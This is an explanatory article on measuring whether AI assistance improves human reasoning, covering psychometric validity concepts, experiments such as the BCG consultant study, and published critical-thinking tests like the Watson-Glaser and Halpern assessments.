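# Measuring Whether AI Help Improves Human Reasoning

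## What it means for AI help to improve a person's thinking

People who write, analyse or judge with the help of an AI system often produce better work than they would have alone, but this doesn't show that they think better. Researchers in psychology, education and computer science have tried several ways of measuring whether they do. The AI in their studies is usually a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that produces text in response to written requests. Researchers can't observe reasoning directly, so they infer it from what people write, choose or predict. That inference is much less reliable now that machines can do these things too.

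Suppose an analyst at a government ministry must judge, in two pages, whether a neighbouring country will lift its ban on grain exports before the next harvest. She has a trade official's speech, some price data and the history of two earlier bans. She gives a draft to an AI, which comments that she relies on the speech without considering what the official stood to gain by it, that she calls an end to the ban "very likely" in the summary although the evidence in the body supports less confidence, and that the country might lift the ban only for some buyers. She revises the report and sends it to her head of department, who finds it much improved.

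The head of department might well conclude that the AI improved her thinking. That could mean any of the following:

1. The report is better reasoned. Its evidence and arguments support its conclusion more firmly than the draft's did.
2. She reasoned better while writing it. She thought about the official's motives, say, and saw for herself why "very likely" was too strong.
3. She now reasons better without the AI, for instance on next month's question about a different country.

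Any one of these can be true while the others are false. If she accepted all three comments without thinking about them, only the report has improved. If one comment was wrong, and she worked out why and ignored it, she may have reasoned better without changing the report. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, makes this point with the example of a strategy draft. The draft can be equally novel and useful whether its author reworked the AI's proposals or took the first response, so anyone who wants to know what the author contributed has to look at how the draft was written.

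### Effects with a technology and effects of it

In education research, *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) drew a related distinction between *effects with* a technology and *effects of* it. Effects with a technology occur while a person is working with it, whereas effects of it, also called cognitive residue, appear later, when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) gives the example of a piano student who practices with a metronome. Playing more rhythmically while the metronome ticks is an effect with it, and having a better general sense of rhythm afterward is an effect of it.

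The analyst's better report is an effect "with" the AI, and better reasoning next month would be an effect "of" it. Her reasoning during the revision is harder to classify, because it happens in partnership with the AI but is her own mental work, which a reader of the finished report cannot see. It still matters, because Salomon and colleagues held that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement in the partnership.

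In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) argued that better thinking includes what people can do with support, not only lasting gains in what they can do unaided. He contrasted the "person-solo" with the "person-plus", meaning the person together with notebooks, tools and colleagues. If a history student keeps a well-organised notebook, he suggested, the student and the notebook together have learned what is in it, and what matters is how easily the student can get at the knowledge, wherever it is stored. Engineers design bridges with tables, drawings and design software, so a test that takes all of these away measures something they seldom do. Perkins also thought that using such supports well was a skill in itself. Students with word processors mostly used them to correct spelling and make small changes of style, while experienced writers used them to restructure their texts.

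This argument has some merit. The ministry receives the joint product of the analyst and her AI, and if the AI is always available, it may never need her unaided work. But Perkins's notebook could not write the history essay. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a calculator computes without deciding what to compute, whereas a language model can often produce a complete and correct answer from the task description alone. Good work is therefore less reliable evidence of a capable person when it is done with a language model than when it is done with a notebook. Peh and colleagues, who are designing a test of how well people work with AI, add that people cannot correct or defend work they cannot explain. They want testers to observe the person both with and without the AI, and to keep the two results separate.

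### Four scores for one analyst

Invented numbers show what each observation is useful for. Suppose trained raters score reports out of 100 for how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and all the questions are equally hard.

- Working unaided, the analyst scores 50.
- With the AI's help, she scores 70. This is her assisted performance.
- The AI, given the same question and the same sources with no person involved, scores 72. This is the AI-alone baseline.
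- A month later, unaided again on a new question, she scores 48.

| Comparison | Difference | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted against unaided | 70 − 50 = +20 | Whether the report is better reasoned |
| Assisted against AI alone | 70 − 72 = −2 | Whether she added anything to what the AI can do by itself |
| Unaided a month later against unaided at first | 48 − 50 = −2 | Whether she now reasons better without the AI |

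The 20-point gain is good for the report's readers, but it is very weak evidence that the analyst's thinking improved, because a colleague who pasted the question into the AI and sent the reply unread would show a gain of 22 points. The gain is evidence of a better report only if the raters scored the reasoning and did not just reward smoother prose.

None of the three comparisons directly tests whether she reasoned better while writing. The AI-alone baseline comes closest. If she had scored 85 with an AI that scores 72 alone, her own judgement would have been the obvious explanation for the extra 13 points. She scored 70, so there are no extra points to explain, but she may still have contributed. For example, she may have caught two of the AI's mistakes and added three of her own, and her total score would not show either. Finding out requires evidence of how she worked, such as successive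 drafts or a record of which comments she rejected and why. Peh and colleagues propose something simpler for their own test. After the candidate submits the work, the examiner switches the AI off and asks short questions about the work. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes what the work says, even where the work is wrong. Peh and colleagues cite earlier research on programming courses in which about a third of students struggled to explain code they had handed in, including many whose code had passed every test.

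Of the four scores, only the one a month later could show an effect of the AI in Salomon's sense, and it shows no improvement. A fair comparison would also need analysts who had spent the month without AI, because everyone's scores might have drifted. Experiments that do retest people have found losses in some settings and gains in others.

Published research mostly makes the comparison in the table's top row. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine experiments in which people worked with generative AI. They gathered 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences between two conditions) from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9 per cent, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below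 the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The invented analyst, who scored well above her own unaided score and slightly below the machine's, is therefore a realistic example.

In the same analysis, among experiments that also tested the AI alone, people gained a lot from AI when it was better at the task than they were, but not when they were better. This would be expected if much of the gain came from the AI's own ability, with people relaying its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory, though, and the experiments differ so much that their averages predict little about any single workplace. The estimates also measure only performance during the task, not lasting skill.

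Researchers sometimes present assisted scores as if they showed lasting skill. Psychologists use *performance* for what a person does during a task, with whatever support is available, and *learning* for a lasting change that the person can carry to new tasks. A student who crams the night before an exam may perform well and remember little. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, found that a meta-analysis of 69 studies confused the two. The meta-analysis was meant to examine the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on student learning, but it reported an improvement of 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance". Yan and colleagues think this large figure probably reflects immediate success on the task.

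### Construct, score, reliability and validity

Four terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, make these problems easier to state. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a *construct* as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure", such as reasoning ability. A *score* is the number or category that a scoring procedure assigns to someone's answers or work, such as the analyst's 70.

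*Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result with other raters, other questions or on another day. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

X = T + E, reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Suppose that analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.75. A quarter of the variance of 100 is then error, so a single score is typically off by about 5 points (the square root of 25). The difference between two scores contains two errors and is typically off by about 7 points (the square root of 25 + 25). On these assumptions, the analyst's fall from 50 to 48 and her 2-point deficit against the AI could easily be due to error alone. The 20-point gain is nearly three times the typical error and is probably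 real.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores. It is a property of the interpretation, not the test. This distinction matters when people have AI help, because the same score of 70 can be a valid measure of how well reasoned a report is without being a valid measure of how well the analyst reasons. *Construct validity* is the narrower matter of how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Even a perfectly reliable score can lack construct validity, for several reasons.

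### Reasoning, critical thinking and right answers

*Reasoning* here means working from evidence and arguments to a conclusion. The *quality of reasoning* in a written report is how well its stated evidence and arguments support its stated conclusion, not how well it reads or how many people it persuades.

*Critical thinking* is a wider idea, and educators disagreed about it for much of the 1980s. The American Philosophical Association's committee on pre-college philosophy asked Peter Facione to investigate. Facione's *Critical Thinking* (1990) reports the resulting Delphi study, in which experts answered successive rounds of written questions and reconsidered their views after reading each other's anonymous replies. The 46 panellists, about half of them philosophers, agreed to define critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation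 and inference, and in an explanation of the considerations behind the judgement. They listed those five skills and self-regulation as the core skills. Over 95 per cent considered analysis, evaluation and inference central, and roughly 87 per cent said the same of the other three.

The panel also held that a good critical thinker needs both skills and certain dispositions, such as curiosity, open-mindedness and a willingness to reconsider. In its view, someone who has the skills but fails to use them appropriately hardly qualifies.

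Self-regulation, which means applying the other skills to one's own thinking, deserves particular attention here because the analyst left it to the AI. When the AI commented that "very likely" was too strong, it checked an inference that a self-regulating thinker would have checked herself. The revised report shows the result of that check but not who made it. One of the panel's assessment experts also warned that self-regulation would be very hard to test with pencil and paper. The panel found that critical thinking skills cut across subjects but that using them well in a given field often takes knowledge of that field, so an AI could also strengthen the report merely by supplying a fact about the grain trade.

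Facione wrote that assessment should look at the thinking behind an answer, in addition to the answer's correctness or in place of it. On uncertain questions, good reasoning can easily lead to a wrong answer, and poor reasoning to a right one. Suppose the analyst puts the chance that the ban ends at 80 per cent because domestic prices are falling, the coming harvest looks good, and both earlier bans ended under the same conditions. Then floods destroy the crop and the ban stays. She reasoned well, but the less likely outcome happened, as it should one time in five. Suppose instead that a colleague predicts the end of the ban because it has lasted eleven months, as long as the previous one did. The ban ends and his prediction is correct, but the length of the previous ban was almost no evidence for it.

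Researchers have approached the problem with several kinds of measures. People can take standardised critical-thinking tests with fixed scoring rules, complete questionnaires about their own thinking, or be retested on a comparable task without the AI. Raters can score written work against a rubric (a list of criteria with described levels) or pick the better of two texts, and some researchers now use language models for this. Researchers can also score argument maps, which are diagrams of which claims support or oppose which others. Forecasting studies compare people's stated probabilities with what later happened. Experiments on AI oversight measure how often people correctly judge whether an AI's answer is right.

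## Construct validity: whether a higher score shows better thinking

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out a theory of how to justify a test score for something that can't be observed directly. Both were members of an American Psychological Association committee that was drafting standards for published tests in the early 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* starts with the easy case. An employer who wants to predict how well people will do a job can correlate a test with their later performance, and needn't care what the test involves. But a quality like anxiety or reasoning has no outside measure that everyone accepts. Even a psychiatrist's rating of a patient is just one more imperfect sign.

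The researcher then has to say what else should be true if the score measures reasoning, and check. For example, people who reason well should notice contradictions between sources more often than others do, and should lower their confidence when someone discredits a key piece of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl called such a system of expected relations a *nomological network*. Each prediction that comes true gives some support to the claim that the score measures reasoning. When a prediction fails, the score may not measure reasoning, the theory of reasoning may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed, and a single result seldom shows which.

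Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995) took the same view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which summarised the general theory of validity he had published in 1989. He used "score" for any summary of performance, including a judge's rating, and noted that scores can describe objects, as in a grain analyst's report, as well as people.

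Michael Kane, another validity theorist, made the idea practical by having researchers write out the interpretation as an argument and gather evidence for each assumption in it. In one example, Kane examined seven assumptions behind using a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that Kane had left out the assumption that strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others, as a total score allows. A total score on a rubric for reports works the same way, so neat organisation can make up for a bad inference.

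### Evidence for and against a reading of a score

*Convergent evidence* is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If raters' scores measure reasoning, a separate team that maps each report's arguments should find fewer unsupported claims in the reports with high scores. *Discriminant evidence* shows that the score is distinct from measures of other things, such as the report's length or the writer's vocabulary. *Criterion evidence* is a relation between the score and an outcome that matters outside the test. For instance, analysts whose reports score well might make more accurate forecasts over the following year.

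Messick considered discriminant evidence particularly important because it can rule out rival explanations of a score. Cronbach and Meehl showed how to estimate the problem roughly, using a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation would work for reasoning scores that correlate with fluent prose, but only if reasoning is defined as independent of fluency. Clear thinkers may well write more clearly, in which case some of the overlap is legitimate. An experiment that changes the prose but not the argument would provide better evidence than any correlation.

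*Construct under-representation* occurs when a measure leaves out part of the construct. A rubric that gives credit for citing evidence and answering objections, but not for matching stated confidence to the evidence, would not have penalized the analyst's "very likely." *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something outside the construct affects the scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention a data-interpretation test whose scores depended partly on reasoning skill and partly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true" whatever the question.

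Influences unrelated to reasoning can raise or lower a score. An analyst who writes in her second language may lose points for clumsy sentences, which Messick would call irrelevant difficulty. A colleague who has already read an expert's article on the same export ban benefits from what he would call irrelevant easiness.

### The argument from a higher score to better thinking

Kane's method suits a common inference about AI help: the assisted reports scored higher, so the writers' thinking improved. It depends on four premises.

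1. The score tracks the reasoning in a report and not its style.
2. The reasoning in the report is the writer's own.
3. A given score means the same for assisted and unaided reports.
4. The result holds beyond this task.

The writers' thinking might have improved even if one of these were false, but the higher scores would then be poor evidence of it.

### Style and reasoning in the consultants' experiment

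The best-known case of AI-assisted work that read better but was more often wrong comes from a preregistered experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They first released the results in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published them in March 2026. The experiment used the April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models, so the results don't show what AI can do now.

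The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary of what an AI can do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers therefore used separate groups for two kinds of work. One group of 385 consultants invented and marketed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, which pretests had shown to be within GPT-4's abilities. The other group of 373 worked on a business case in which they had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth.

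BCG staff helped design the brand case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the materials. A spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write good prompts. The consultants had reason to try, since the bottom 5 per cent lost a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus.

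Consultants from BCG graded each recommendation on the brand case as correct or incorrect. Separately, business school students and BCG consultants who had not taken part rated from 1 to 10 how clear, persuasive and coherent its reasoning was. Nobody told these raters the right answer.

| Condition | Correct | Mean coherence rating | Mean time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 | 38 minutes |
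| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 7.33 | 26 minutes |

The two AI groups together were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI, but their ratings were higher. The consultants with the prompting overview were right least often and got the highest ratings.

AI also raised the ratings of wrong answers alone. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.33 without AI, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that AI added between 1.4 and 1.8 points. A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 would therefore score about 7, well above the 5.95 average for correct recommendations written without it. This comparison is weaker than the one in the table because only about 20 of the 105 wrong answers came from people without AI, and consultants who failed unaided were probably less able than many of those whom the AI misled. The estimates adjust for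 each person's coherence rating on the baseline task, which reduces this difference in ability but may not remove it.

The coherence ratings may still be good measures of coherence, but they don't measure how well the evidence supported the advice. A wrong answer doesn't always show bad reasoning. The analyst's forecast, for example, was sensible even though a flood made it wrong. But in the brand case, the file contained the evidence for the right answer, so a consultant who gave the wrong one had usually missed or misread something.

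The shoe tasks had no right answers, so the only evidence of improvement was the graders' ratings. The average rating was 4.38 without AI. It was 1.31 points (about 30 per cent) higher with GPT-4 and 1.48 points (about 34 per cent) higher with GPT-4 and the overview. Dell'Acqua and colleagues checked whether polish affected the ratings. Controlling for the number of spelling and grammar mistakes hardly changed the result, and specialists in shoe design who graded all 18 tasks found even larger gains. The researchers call this strong evidence that AI-generated content was not systematically fooling the graders.

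It does rule out that the graders were rewarding clean spelling. Fluency and confident structure are harder to adjust for, and specialists may like them as much as anyone does. The researchers list possible bias in the subjective ratings as a key limitation.

Newer experiments on writing with AI try to separate the quality of reasoning from the quality of writing from the start. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), two school teachers scored the first and final versions of students' argumentative essays separately for logical cogency and rhetorical effectiveness, without knowing the version or the student's experimental condition. In *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), two coders scored insight separately from organisation and coherence, using the same rubric for texts people wrote with AI support and texts they wrote after losing it.

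Readers can see whether only the style has improved if researchers report each mark separately. *The Agency Gap* also combines its marks into a composite, which brings back the problem that Messick saw in Kane's algebra test. Separate marks also don't guarantee separate judgements, because a teacher who enjoys an essay may give it a higher mark for logic too. The best check is a task like the brand case, where the researchers know what a careful reader of the evidence should conclude.

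### Whose reasoning is in the report

Even perfect judges of reasoning would give a high score to the colleague who sends off the AI's reply unread.

Coaching posed a milder form of this problem for test designers. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, argue that a test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both a pupil's score and the pupil's schoolwork, but that it is a poor measure if only the score improves. AI help poses a more serious problem because a person can submit AI-written text without thinking about it, whereas a coached pupil still has to produce the answers.

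A recent experiment gives some idea of how much of the reasoning the writer retains. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information about a business problem. The participants had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Right after submitting their replies, all participants had to state the root cause of the problem and answer some recall questions without the assistant.

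AI raised the scores for the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. On the follow-up questions, people who had used AI had an advantage of only 0.17 in the first group, and their advantage in the second was small enough to be due to chance. These are different tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the advantage evidently depended on having the assistant. But people who had used AI understood the problem at least as well as those who had not, and Cruces and colleagues reasonably conclude that the gains did not come purely from delegating the work.

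The researchers also divided the AI users by how heavily they relied on the assistant and how much time and effort they put in. Heavy users wrote strong replies whether or not they made much effort. Only those who combined heavy use with sustained effort did substantially better on the follow-up. Since participants chose how hard to work, this difference may partly reflect what sort of people they were. Even so, a reader couldn't have told from a strong reply how well its sender understood it.

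To learn how people reach their answers on a test, Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching them take it, and Messick suggested asking them afterwards or having them think aloud. A chat log can show that the analyst pasted in a paragraph about the trade official's motives, but not whether she first checked it against the speech. Follow-up questions like those Cruces and colleagues asked give better evidence of whether she did.

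### Measurement invariance

Comparing assisted with unaided scores also assumes *measurement invariance*, which means that reports with equally good reasoning get the same score on average, whichever way people produced them. A simple model makes the assumption precise:

score = a + b × quality of reasoning + error

Here *a* is the part of a report's score that doesn't depend on its quality, and *b* is how much the score rises with quality. Invariance requires both to be the same with and without AI. Suppose that polished prose adds 8 points to every assisted report's score. Then *a* is 8 points higher for assisted work, and only 12 points of the analyst's 20-point gain come from better reasoning. If *b* is lower for assisted work because strong and weak reports look more alike, raters will also miss real differences between assisted reports.

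Invariance can easily fail even when raters are careful, because they rely on cues. In unaided work, a paragraph that answers an objection is a fairly good sign that the writer has thought about the objection and adjusted the conclusion to fit. An AI can write such a paragraph for any conclusion with little effort, so in AI-assisted work the same paragraph is much weaker evidence that the conclusion has survived the objection.

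The BCG figures allow a rough check. Without AI, correct recommendations averaged 5.95 for coherence and wrong ones 5.33. Adding the estimated effects of GPT-4 gives about 6.7 for correct recommendations and 7.1 for wrong ones. With GPT-4 and the prompting overview, the figures are about 7.4 and 6.8. So AI-assisted work got higher ratings at the same level of correctness, as we would expect if *a* were higher. It is unclear whether the ratings also became worse at separating right from wrong, since this happened in only one of the AI groups and the estimates for wrong answers are imprecise. Correctness is only a rough measure of reasoning quality, so some of the increase may reflect better arguments.

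Raters' opinions of AI may also distort their scores. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) compares people's scores for two texts with their views of AI writing in five respects, including its style, creativity and logic. Only their view of its logic was clearly related to which text they scored higher. The researchers infer that raters' beliefs influenced their scores, but a questionnaire can't rule out that reading the texts influenced their beliefs instead. If the researchers are right, a rater who thinks AI is logical and one who thinks it isn't could give the same assisted report different scores for reasoning.

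To test directly whether writing style affects scores, researchers could have an AI rewrite the prose of reports written without AI help, then ask experts to confirm that each argument was unchanged. If the scores reflect only reasoning, they should stay the same. Any rise would estimate the bonus for style, which researchers could subtract from the gains they report. They could also plant flaws in fluent reports to test whether raters still respond to quality when the prose is good.

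### Whether the result holds beyond the task

In the BCG experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 scored higher on the 18 shoe tasks, including the analytical questions, but did worse on the brand case. Both halves involved the same firm, the same model and consultants with similar backgrounds. A researcher who had run only the shoe half would have concluded that GPT-4 made consultants better at analysis.

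Messick described why studies of realistic work are prone to this. Long, complex tasks take so much time that people can do only a few, and scores on a few tasks may not generalise to the whole domain. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that the brand case has the same weakness. It is a single task that they chose because GPT-4 would fail at it, so it can't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Its results also come from only one model. A newer AI might well read the interviews correctly and raise the share of right answers, but mislead people on some other case that nobody has identified yet.

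Evidence for a general claim would come from many tasks chosen to represent the work, including some that the AI does badly by itself. Even that would show only what Salomon and colleagues called an effect with the technology (a change in how people perform while using it), not an effect of the technology (a change in what they can do afterward without it).

### The case for scoring the person and the AI together

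A critic could accept all of this and still object, in the spirit of Perkins's "person-plus", that it concerns the wrong construct if analysts will always have an AI. Validity theory supports the objection. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (Messick, 1992) distinguishes between assessing a performance for its own sake and using it to infer someone's competence. A ministry that only wants good reports can assess the reports for their own sake, and then it doesn't matter whose reasoning is in them.

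Whether an influence is irrelevant also depends on the construct. Messick's 1995 paper gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be considered irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wanted pupils to have. Similarly, skill in prompting an AI could be irrelevant to a measure of unaided reasoning but an essential part of a measure of analysis with AI.

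*When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) argues that unaided English-language tests may suffer from under-representation. Graduate students who routinely outline, revise and check their claims with AI tools work quite differently in a timed, supervised essay, so the essay may cover only a narrow part of the writing that universities want its score to predict. The paper acknowledges that assisted scores have problems too, because they may reflect prompting strategy and familiarity with the tool as well as command of the language. An admissions officer who sees only "Writing: 25/30" can't tell which of these earned the marks.

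The critic seems to be right about decisions on reports and tools. Scoring the joint product removes the premise about authorship, but the score still has to track sound reasoning. If a firm had judged its consultants and GPT-4 together on coherence, it would have counted the brand case as a success for the AI, even though the advice had become worse.

Joint scores are less useful for decisions about people. In the Argentine experiment, participants with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations without AI but by only 0.14 with it. An employer who tested applicants only with AI would miss much of the difference in what they can do without it. That difference may not matter for work the AI does well, but it matters when someone has to notice that the AI is wrong.

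Even then, an unaided test would not be enough. Consultants without AI solved the brand case 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those with GPT-4 and the overview. Because chance decided who got the AI, at least six in ten of the people who went wrong in the second group would probably have been right on their own, so they had the ability but didn't use it. Most of them would have passed a test without AI, and they would also have passed a joint test made up of tasks that GPT-4 does well. To catch this failure, an employer has to score people working with the AI on some tasks that the AI gets wrong, and the graders have to know the right answers.

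## Standardised tests and questionnaires

The grain analyst's ministry could write its own test of whether a month with an AI had changed her reasoning. Most researchers use a published test instead, because its developers have already chosen the questions, settled the right answers and tried them on large groups of people. *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking* (Butler, 2024) compares eight instruments, including these five tests of skill.

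| Test | Length | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Watson-Glaser II | 40 items, 30 minutes | Judge inferences, assumptions and arguments based on short passages |
| California Critical Thinking Skills Test | 40 items, 55 minutes | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday scenarios |
| Cornell Critical Thinking Test | 52–76 items, 50 minutes | Judge what the evidence supports, which sources are credible and what an argument assumes |
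| Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment | 20–40 items, 20–45 minutes | Respond to everyday situations, partly in their own words |
| Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test | One letter, 40 minutes | Write a critique of the letter's arguments |

On the first three tests, people get a point for each answer that matches the publisher's key. Graders also mark short written answers on the Halpern test. *Beyond Static Snapshots* describes the Ennis-Weir letter as eight paragraphs calling for a city-wide ban on overnight street parking, each with a built-in flaw such as a false analogy. The candidate has to find and explain the flaws. A grader gives up to three points for each paragraph and can take one off for a bad judgement.

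Psychologists who study judgement have their own tests. Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005) has three questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (2016) because they think intelligence tests leave out much of what makes people rational. It takes about three hours, and its 20 subtests cover topics including probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and the tendency to favour one's own side.

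### Two invented questions

This question is of the Watson-Glaser type:

> A district offered all 200 of its farmers a free soil test, and 120 accepted. Within a year, 90 of those 120 had changed their fertiliser, as had 20 of the 80 who declined.
>
> Proposed inference: The soil tests led some farmers to change their fertiliser.

The candidate chooses from "true", "probably true", "insufficient data", "probably false" and "false". Three-quarters of the farmers who took the soil test changed fertiliser, compared with a quarter of those who declined. "True" is too strong because the passage doesn't say why anyone changed, and nothing in it supports either "false" option. The answer marked correct would probably be "probably true", because the gap is large and a soil test is an obvious reason to change fertiliser.

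Farmers who were already thinking of changing may have been the keenest to have their soil tested. A candidate who notices this might choose "insufficient data" and lose the point. The answer key is still defensible, because the inference is only about "some" farmers, but that candidate may have thought harder about the passage than one who earned the point.

A reflection question looks like this:

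> A theatre ticket and a programme cost £23 together. The ticket costs £20 more than the programme. How much is the programme?

In one question, a ticket and a programme cost £23 together, the ticket costs £20 more than the programme, and people have to work out the price of the programme. If the programme costs *p*, then *p* + (*p* + 20) = 23, so *p* is £1.50. Most people think of £3 first, but then the ticket would cost £23 and the two together £26. The sum is easy, and the question is meant to test whether people check the first answer they think of.

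### Reliability and overlap with intelligence

Publishers mostly report *internal consistency*, a form of reliability based on how well people's answers to different questions in one sitting agree. It is about 0.8 for the Watson-Glaser, a little under 0.9 for the Halpern test and about 0.7 for the original California test. Figures for the advanced form of the Cornell test range from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8. Internal consistency is above 0.8 for Stanovich, West and Toplak's long assessment, but seldom above 0.7 for the three reflection questions. For an essay test such as the Ennis-Weir, the main worry is whether two graders would give the same marks, and *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking* lists no evidence of that test's reliability.

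Scores on all these tests correlate with measures of general intelligence. For the Watson-Glaser, California, Cornell and Halpern tests, the correlation with intelligence or college admission tests is typically about 0.4 to 0.6. It is near the bottom of that range for the reflection questions and reaches about 0.7 for the long assessment of rationality, although that assessment was designed to capture what intelligence tests miss.

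Measurement error makes such correlations look smaller than they are. Suppose a critical-thinking test with a reliability of 0.8 correlates 0.5 with an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.95. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives an estimate of the correlation between true scores:

0.5 / √(0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.57

The square of 0.57 is about 0.33, so intelligence would account for about a third of the real differences in critical-thinking scores. The other two thirds would come from things an intelligence test doesn't measure, although some of these may be reading skill or practice with tests of this kind.

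The overlap with intelligence wouldn't bias an experiment that randomly assigned people to use AI or not, because both groups would be about equally intelligent. But it might make the test insensitive, because intelligence changes slowly in adults and a score that depends on it may barely change after a month of better or worse habits. Students have gained on the California test after courses in argument mapping, so scores can change. Still, a ministry that found no change in its analysts would struggle to tell whether AI had no effect or the test was too insensitive to detect one.

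### Whether scores predict real decisions

Of these tests, the Halpern test has the best evidence that it measures something useful. In *Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment Predicts Real-World Outcomes of Critical Thinking*, Butler (2012) gave students and other adults the test and a list of bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, in areas such as health, money, education and the law. People with higher scores had experienced fewer of these outcomes. The correlation was −0.38, so the scores accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in bad outcomes. *The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment and real-world outcomes* (Butler, Dwyer and colleagues, 2012) extended the work across several countries.

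These results could simply mean that intelligent people make fewer mistakes. Butler, Pentoney and Bong (2017), in *Predicting real-world outcomes*, therefore measured both intelligence and critical thinking. People who scored higher on either reported fewer negative events, and critical thinking was the stronger predictor. According to The Psychologist (2017), a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the 244 participants were a mix of students and adults recruited online, and the intelligence test covered memory, visual processing and quantitative reasoning. None of these is verbal, but *The Nature and Measure of Critical Thinking* lists verbal reasoning among the skills in the Halpern test. Part of the Halpern test's advantage may therefore come from verbal ability that the intelligence test did not measure.

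The outcomes are also self-reported, and some people forget their mistakes or prefer not to admit them. Money and age affect how often things go wrong, too. Even so, this is better evidence than most of the other tests have. The reflection questions did less well on a similar check. Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes*, found that scores predicted how people's decisions had turned out, but did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for personality and decision-making style.

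### Disputed keys, narrow content and familiar questions

Critics have long complained that some Watson-Glaser answers are debatable, like the answer to the soil-test question. Test developers reply that they try out every item and drop those that high scorers get wrong as often as low scorers do. This removes the worst items, but it can't show that the answer key is right where high scorers share the test writer's assumptions. The rare candidate with a good objection still loses the point. *Creativity, Critical Thinking, Communication, and Collaboration* notes that employers around the world use the Watson-Glaser for hiring and promotion, and that its construct validity has limitations.

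The philosopher John McPeck raised another complaint, about content. He argued that thinking is always about something, and that a person who reasons well about medicine may reason badly about contracts. Defenders can answer that the skills cut across subjects, as Facione's panel held, and that passages on everyday matters give nobody an unfair advantage. But a short passage with five possible answers leaves out much of the analyst's job, such as deciding which documents matter and noticing for herself that the trade official had a motive. The Halpern test comes closer because people have to respond in their own words before they see any options. The Ennis-Weir also comes closer, though it needs graders.

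The reflection questions are meant to catch people by surprise, but they have become famous. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) cite research in which 40 to 50 per cent or more of online and student participants had seen such questions before. They also cite evidence that scores largely reflect intelligence and skill with numbers. Researchers have responded with newer questions that need little arithmetic, and Lau and colleagues gave four of these to 376 American adults. About 84 per cent correctly said how many sheep a farmer has left when all but eight die, but only 35 per cent realised that a hole contains no dirt. Defenders of the original questions add that familiarity raises scores without much changing how people rank. The questions may therefore be good enough for ranking people, but not for measuring whether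 someone has improved, because everyone has seen them by the second test.

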